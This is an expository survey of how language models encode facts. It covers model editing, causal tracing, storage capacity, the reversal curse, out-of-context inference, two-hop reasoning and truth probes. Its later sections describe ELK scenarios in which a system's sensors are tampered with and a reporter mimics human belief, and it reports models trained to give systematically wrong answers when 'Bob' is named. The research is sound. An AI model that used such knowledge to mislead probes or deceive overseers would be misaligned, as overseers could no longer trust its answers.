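Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After each edit, GPT-2 gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for nearly all the original prompts and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. That figure fell to 40.4 per cent when they used ordinary further training on one layer instead. One ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from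 physics to medicine. The model then wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor.

### Does a fact have a location?

The edit's success does not necessarily mean that it changed the weights that held the fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, edited each one at several layers, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

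Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editors normally change, yet edits to the usual layers still succeeded. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing the true answer or making it more probable, since the location of a fact might matter more for those tasks. Across all the variants and editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

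One proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights held the original fact. If an editor makes a model answer "Vienna" for Velinga, the weights that produced "Trieste" may still be there, which is a problem for anyone who wants to delete the fact.

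Tracing still shows which activations carry the answer while the model processes a particular prompt. Researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once, which makes the location even less precise. Neither tracing nor editing supports the claim that each fact is stored in one place in the weights.

Later evidence also points towards distributed storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, removed all the MLP layers from small models and found that, with enough training, the models stored as many facts per parameter as before, so attention layers can evidently store facts too. The tracing and editing experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, but causal tracing has stayed in use. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes it as a central framework for interpreting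 models. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reflects how far research has moved from the idea that a fact has a single location. Edits, by contrast, can have a clear location, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer was changed.

### Facts a model can recite but not answer

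With a commercial model, it is hard to know how often the training text contained a fact, or whether it contained the test question itself. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

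When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the biography up to a fact, they predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. But they answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in different orders, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

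Probes at different points in the biographies showed why. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where it was nearly always right. The model had apparently linked the employer to the combination of birth date, university and subject. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text, because the model had tied the facts to the person's name.

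In the terms used above, the model learned the wrong key from the single biography. A model trained this way on one encyclopedia entry about Velinga could produce "Trieste" at the right point in the entry and still fail when asked where she was born. That fact would count as encoded in Calderon and colleagues' test, which supplies the article up to the answer. A tester who only asked questions would probably miss it, even after training the model to answer similar ones.

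These models were trained only on biographies, so the result may exaggerate the problem for models trained on varied text. Two further experiments suggest that it does. In one, only some of the people had several biographies, but accuracy also rose for those who had just one. In the other, the training text included questions about half of the people from the start, and the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the rest, even when each had only one biography. A commercial model might therefore learn to connect names with birthplaces from many texts about famous musicians, and then do the same for a cellist who appears in only one article.

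### How many facts fit

Researchers can use the same invented people to measure how much a model can store. Choosing one of 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A birth date takes another 16, and the full biography comes to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The place of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer.

In the 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of people and the size of the model, and calculated from the models' predictions how many bits of this information they had learned. They counted only the names and the facts, not the wording of the sentences. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Storing each trained parameter with 8 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference,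 but using 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token lost little capacity. One design with 32 alternative sub-networks used 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each token, and its capacity was 1.3 times lower.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. A string like this contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and no general rule can help to predict it. They then measured how much the trained model would shorten the string if someone used it for compression:

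memorised bits = 704 − (−log₂ P(string | model))

If the model gives a 704-bit string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, someone with the model needs only 100 bits to write the string down, so the model has memorised the other 604. The total memorised is the sum of these savings over all the strings. As the dataset grew, this total rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

The two studies measure different things. In random strings, the model has to memorise every bit, and every bit counts. The biographies also contain sentence patterns, which take up some of the model's capacity but aren't counted. The model can also learn to give the facts in the biographies in answer to a question, at least when the wording varies, whereas a random string only has to become more predictable. The training also differed, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap.

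For a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimates come to:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Biographical facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 | 16 billion bits (2 GB) |
| Biographical facts, each seen 100 times | 1 | 8 billion bits (1 GB) |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB) |

At 47.6 bits per person, 16 billion bits would hold the biographical details of about 336 million people, excluding their names. This is still very little compared with the amount of text used to train such a model. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it would have only about 0.002 bits of storage per token, so it can't have memorised most of its training text word for word, though it may have memorised particular passages. In experiments with ordinary text, Morris and colleagues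 found that models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and then relied more on general patterns.

These totals are rough because both studies measured capacity in models far smaller than 8 billion parameters, and their figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

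Spare capacity also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a rare fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, the model's capacity to store useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a reliable site, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. So a model with room for hundreds of millions of biographies could still fail to learn a birthplace that appears in only one obscure article.

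### Facts that work in one direction

A model may need to learn a fact separately for each direction in which someone might ask about it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model then produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When the training text put the name first, the model almost never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact made no difference, because they all kept the same order. But models could easily reverse a statement if it was in the prompt.

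This fits the account of recall given earlier. Training on "Nora Velinga was born in Trieste" helps the model retrieve "Trieste" at the end of her name, but doesn't train it to retrieve "Velinga" from "Trieste". ROME edits have the same limit, and Meng and colleagues note that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

The birthplace itself would make a poor test, though, because "Who was born in Trieste?" has many right answers, and a model that doesn't name Velinga hasn't made a mistake. A fair test needs a description that fits only one person. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out more generally that swapping the two ends of a statement doesn't always produce a valid question.

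Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. Models have since improved, at least on well-documented facts. Calderon and colleagues found a gap of about nine percentage points in GPT-5. The two tests used different facts, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved. Wikipedia facts may also appear in both orders in the training text, in which case the model wouldn't need to reverse anything. Calderon and colleagues found no such gap on multiple-choice questions, where the model doesn't need to reverse the fact either, because it can start from the name among the options and check whether the description fits.

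Changes to training can reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate from near zero to 50 per cent by changing the data used for further training.

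A model that recalls a fact in both directions may still not have a single record of it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained with methods that overcome the reversal curse. The models recalled facts in both directions only if training had required them to predict the name as well as the description. Probes and comparisons of their activations suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. Removing the link from Velinga to her birthplace might therefore leave the reverse link intact.

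## Facts that no training document states

In the experiments described so far, some training text stated each fact outright, even if only once or in an inconvenient order. But training also fits the weights to patterns across many documents, which together can imply a fact that none of them states. When a researcher recovers such a fact, it isn't always clear whether the model inferred it, during training or while answering, or the researcher inferred it afterwards, using the model as evidence.

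### Compounds ranked ahead of the literature

Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity. To look for new ones, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, used Word2vec, a much simpler system than a language model. It gives each word in a body of text a single vector and adjusts the vectors until they are good at predicting which words appear near each other. Words used in similar contexts therefore end up with similar vectors. The researchers trained it on about 1.5 million abstracts, with 200 numbers per word and no built-in chemistry. Word2vec treats a chemical formula as just another word, so they could compare any compound with the word "thermoelectric":

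similarity = (c · t) / (|c| |t|)

Here t is the vector for "thermoelectric", and c is the vector that Word2vec uses to predict the compound as a neighbouring word. A high value means the two words are likely to appear together. Some compounds scored high even though no abstract had mentioned them alongside "thermoelectric" or a related term. The researchers treated these compounds as predictions.

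To test the method on past discoveries, the researchers trained new vectors for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only earlier abstracts. They listed the 50 highest-ranked compounds not yet linked to thermoelectrics in those abstracts, then checked which ones were in later abstracts. On average, a listed compound was eight times as likely as a random unstudied one to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years, and three times as likely as a random compound with a computed band gap, a property that most thermoelectrics need. The top five from abstracts before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which was first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Two others took eight or nine years to appear in the literature as good thermoelectrics. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, perhaps because they contain toxic or expensive elements.

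A hit in this test means only that someone later studied the compound. Materials scientists read the same abstracts and may have followed the same associations, so the method may partly have predicted what they would choose to study. Two other checks measure the quality of the predictions more directly. In physics calculations, the top ten predictions had an average power factor, a main component of thermoelectric performance, of 40.8, compared with 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factor, compared with 0.31 for the physics calculations, though some abstracts may already have described those materials favorably.

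The researchers could also trace the predictions to associations between words. The compound CsAgGa₂Se₄, for instance, is likely to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are associated with "thermoelectric". Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that the algorithm could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". That description seems right. The vectors contained evidence about CuGaTe₂, but people chose the comparison word, removed the compounds already known and later measured the material. The same vectors produce a different list when the target word is "ferroelectric". It would be an overstatement to say that the vectors held the fact that CuGaTe₂ is a good thermoelectric, since they supported untested compounds about as strongly.

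### A board recovered from move lists

In the board game Othello, players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves that included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The model still learned to continue games with legal moves, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. It could do this by learning which moves tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the board.

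Probes trained on the activations could recover the positions of the discs. This did not show whether the model used the information, so Li and colleagues edited the activations to match a different board from the one the moves had produced. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the encoded board has a causal role in the model's choice of moves.

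Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can recover the board if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. The first successful probes had been nonlinear, which seemed to mean that the model encoded the board in a complicated way. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. This is the same pattern as in the two-number cipher above, which no linear decoder could read. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy by a method that needs no labelled boards.

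No move list states that a certain square holds a white disc, but the moves and the rules determine it, and the model computes it and uses it. The position exists only in the activations, while the model processes that game. The weights hold a way of working out positions, including positions from games that nobody has played yet.

### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world in Llama 2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. In the largest model, the probe explained 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. Equivalent probes explained 84 per cent of the variation in the years historical figures died, but only 36 per cent for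 the locations of sites within New York City. Llama 2's training text probably stated many of these coordinates and dates, since the places all have Wikipedia articles, but no document would state the overall layout they form.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. A linear probe can still turn this into a latitude:

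latitude ≈ 43 × (in Italy) + 47 × (in Austria) + …

Each bracket is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. The probe would place Trieste in the middle of Italy, which is close enough for a good score on a world map. But the locations would come from the coefficients 43 and 47, which the probe learned from its training coordinates.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true position than it put the place itself. Leaving the country out raised this share from 7 to 16 per cent in the largest model, where guessing would give 50. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model itself had learned some geography. They also found that fixing the activity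 of one neuron that tracked release dates changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) extended the objection by training the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors like those of Tshitoyan and colleagues. A probe on the average of the vectors for the words in a place's name explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in coordinates. A probe on vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, explained 79 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model on the same places. On years of death, the article vectors and the language model did almost equally well.

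These scores are weaker evidence of a map than they seem, because giving every place its country's average position explains 96 to 97 per cent of the variation. Within countries, the language model's predictions correlated only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. The model still did better than the article vectors, with a typical error of 758 kilometres against 2,448. But when Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the probe did worse on every representation than guessing that continent's average position. He concludes that successful decoding can't establish that language models have maps, but not that they lack them. The Othello edits are stronger evidence because, when researchers changed the encoded state of a square, the model's moves changed to fit the new board.

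### Naming City 50337

Asking the model directly also avoids crediting it with the probe's work. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five cities with codes such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris in one example. They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the coded city's distance or compass direction from another place, usually a known city. One statement put City 50337 about 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. That distance places it on a circle around Santiago, and distances from a few other cities would narrow it down to one spot.

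The researchers made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city, adding random errors of up to 200 kilometres and rounding the result. None of the training statements named the hidden city, its country or its food. However, the instructions at the top of each example included the fact that the codes stood for real cities, so the model had information about the kind of answer to give.

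When asked which city a code stood for, the trained models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average, excluding refusals, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice among the five cities. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57 per cent. GPT-4 did much better on such questions.

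GPT-3.5 named Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French town. Treutlein and colleagues chose five large, famous cities for this reason, so the 56 per cent result is weak evidence of how well a model would identify an obscure place.

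The model might have worked out the city only when asked, by recalling many distances at once. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 of the training statements into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked for an immediate answer, but it did no better than the baseline. They concluded that the trained models had probably learned the city during training. In either case, the model made the inference itself, because the question contained only a code number.

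Another of their tasks is harder to classify. They trained models on the results of single coin flips, where the biased coins had a 0.7 or a 0.8 chance of landing on their favoured side. It takes at least 122 flips to tell these apart with 90 per cent confidence. When asked which probability was correct, every model favoured 0.8, including those trained on 0.7. But the models trained on 0.8 favoured it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The coin's bias had affected the models' answers, but the researchers had to compare models to detect this, because those trained on the 0.7 coin still favoured the wrong answer.

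The researchers ran these experiments because developers might try to keep a dangerous fact out of a model by deleting every document that states it. Scattered hints could remain, and the model might infer the fact from them. In 2024, the researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to do this with anything as complex as a real hazard. Later work has also found inferences of this general kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), for example, cites models that can describe the behaviour they have been trained to show.

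### Two facts that do not combine

The model needed thousands of clues to identify City 50337. Models often fail at what would seem a much easier task, combining two plain statements, unless they write out the intermediate step.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training included examples of how to answer two-step questions about other couples. Afterwards, the models could recall the individual facts, and most could say where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned step by step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and both gave the right answer no more probability than an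 answer taken from a different question.

The model could sometimes answer directly if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. With a shared document, though, it may only have learned to associate Russ with Showing. There was clearer evidence when Llama 3 8B was taught one invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and asked for something it already knew about that language. It answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly without written reasoning. No document could have linked the invented person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

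Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer without learning to use it as the start of another lookup. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found direct evidence of a similar problem. Shi trained models on replacement facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models stated the new fact at least 97 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of questions that depended on it, such as who the person's head of state is. They often answered for the old country instead. With its original facts, the same Qwen2.5-7B model got 54 per cent of such questions right.

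Shi then found that the activations at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" in most cases still resembled those for the old country more than those for Japan at the layer where the second lookup finishes using them. Replacing them with the model's usual activations for "Japan" raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions from under 30 per cent to about 54. A training method that aims to produce the same activations brought the model to 71 per cent on the main test, higher than it scored with its own knowledge.

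The second lookup can also fail. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on symbols, using every individual fact and some two-step combinations. The model learned to make new combinations, but only if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. For a one-step question, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. A two-step question requires another lookup in the upper layers, which had not learned to do this for the remaining facts. When the researchers had the model pass its activations through the same layers twice, it could combine those facts too.

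Something similar happens with text. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) extended the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li by giving each person a friend and an enemy. Small models recalled 97 per cent of the single facts but almost never gave the correct birthday for someone's friend. Adding two-step statements about some of the people to the training data raised accuracy for those people to as much as 76 per cent and left it at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues suggest the models had learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

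These models had at most 774 million parameters, so scale might still make a difference. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The models completed "[Name] was born in the year of" almost perfectly when the answer took one step to work out. On a two-step version, only the largest reached about 50 per cent accuracy, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

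Commercial models have gone further. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026) tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step ones, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 per cent for GPT-4. All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. There is a small chance that Gemini used hidden reasoning on some questions, because Google doesn't let users switch its reasoning off.

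A right answer to such a question can also come from a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example, "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The answer is the United States, which a model might well produce from her name alone. They therefore excluded questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt tried to avoid the problem by choosing unrelated facts, such as Tesla's age and radon, which are unlikely to appear in the same sentence.

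### When a consequence counts as held

If holding the premises were enough to hold a conclusion, Balesni's models would have held the birthplace of Russ's spouse all along, together with everything else that follows from their facts. Accounts of tacit belief face the same problem of an endless list. Counting only what a model can answer immediately is too strict, however. Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers carry no information about Tesla or radon and only give the model more tokens to compute with. It would be strange if adding them gave the model facts that it didn't hold before.

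A claim that a model holds a consequence of its training documents should specify the procedure that recovers it, just as a claim about what activations contain has to specify the decoder. Balesni's models could give the spouse's birthplace only when they wrote out their reasoning, and there may be no further fact about whether they "really" held it.

The procedure also has to leave the inference to the model. Shi inserted the activations for "Japan", and the model output the name of the head of state. This showed that the model held the second fact in a usable form. It didn't show that the model had already connected the person to that head of state, because Shi had supplied the connection.

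The generous standard is safer for someone who wants a fact removed. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that gives Velinga's birthplace but leaves one that says she comes from the same city as Italo Svevo. The retrained model might fail when asked directly where she was born, and a tester could conclude that the fact was gone. But a user who asked the model to think step by step could still get "Trieste".

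## Reading facts from activations with probes

A tester who doubts a model's replies about Velinga can look at its activations instead. The activations for "Nora Velinga was born in Trieste" may differ from those for a false sentence in a way a probe can learn to recognise. To train a probe, the tester needs access to the model's activations and a set of statements known to be true or false.

### From labelled statements to a probability

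Training a truth probe takes four steps.

1. Researchers collect true and false statements on several topics. A set that Azaria and Mitchell assembled has 6,084 of them, including "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, where they can reflect the whole sentence.
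3. They fit a list of weights w and a number b so that the formula below gives high values for true statements and low values for false ones. The model itself stays unchanged.
4. They test the probe on a topic that they left out of the training set.

p(true) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the vector of activations, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w · h + b is 2 for the sentence about Trieste and −1 for the same sentence about Vienna, the probe gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27. The tester has to supply both cities, because a probe like this only rates the statements it is given.

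A simpler method, difference in means, sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, which requires no fitting.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model classified 69 to 88 per cent of statements correctly on most topics left out of their training data. They scored 97 per cent on capitals, but this topic overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities. These probes had three extra layers before the sigmoid, which made them more flexible than the formula above.

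A probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". A probe that gives every true statement 0.4 and every false one 0.1 ranks them perfectly, yet with a cut-off of 0.5 it classifies them all as false. Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but scores every false statement above every true one.

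### Labels that people cannot supply

A probe is most useful for facts that people can't check, but nobody can supply the labels needed to train it on those facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrate this with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI system predicts what the security camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage would also look good if someone had tampered with the camera. To predict such footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, although the footage doesn't show it. The problem is how to extract this information from the system.

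People could train a "reporter" to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, much as a probe does, using simple cases where they know what happened. But two very different reporters would get all these cases right. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and people can't label those cases reliably. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces them.

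The same could happen with Velinga. Suppose every biography says she was born in Vienna, but scattered records in the training text show it was Trieste, and the model has worked this out. A probe trained on statements that people had checked might have learned to detect what well-informed people believe, and would then rate "Velinga was born in Vienna" as true. Testing the probe on facts that people have right would not expose this error.

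One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator can answer from the actions and the footage alone. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without conveying what the state represents.

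These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy for which nobody can construct a plausible failure, and a probe that falls short of this standard might still work on existing models.

### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. For each question, they give the model two texts, such as "Was Nora Velinga born in Trieste? Yes" (x⁺) and "Was Nora Velinga born in Trieste? No" (x⁻). They record the activations for both, then subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" text. Otherwise the probe might only learn which word came last. Then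 they fit a linear probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so it stops the probe from giving everything a probability of one half.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
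| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to get the probability of "Yes", which is 0.85 in the first row and 0.15 in the second, although the loss is the same in both. The method can therefore sort answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the more accurate one, which requires some labels, though they also describe a way to avoid this in principle.

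"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten sets of questions, on subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews and common sense. Excluding one model that had trained on most of these sets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs and 83.7 per cent for a supervised probe.

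The researchers mainly wanted to recover the truth when a model's output is false, so they put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. With one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the other models were hardly affected, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the added text may just have been unlike anything in UnifiedQA's training.

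### Prominent features that are not knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth, can reach the minimum CCS loss. For example, a probe could set p(x⁺) to 1 and p(x⁻) to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training would find it.

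Experiments showed that unsupervised probes can learn features other than the one they are meant to find. Researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other unsupervised methods usually separated positive reviews from negative ones without these words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word every time. When the researchers instead added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

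In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers on those texts and gave the correct topic for the others. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why subtracting the averages doesn't prevent this. The subtraction removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, but the next most prominent difference may not be whether the answer is true. Further consistency rules might not help much, because Alice's opinions can be as consistent as the facts, so the human simulator problem remains unsolved. Supervised probes did well in all these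 experiments, but they need labels.

### Models that err for Bob

To test whether probes follow the truth or the output, researchers need a model whose output is false even though it has the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. For example, when a prompt containing "Bob" asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers yes if the city is east of Greenwich and no otherwise, so it is right about Trieste but wrong about New York and Sydney. In arithmetic, "Bob" prompts lead the model to accept sums whose first digit is one too high.

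A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer that the model is about to give. For Alice these are the same. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts separates them, and the researchers measured the result as follows:

share of gap recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

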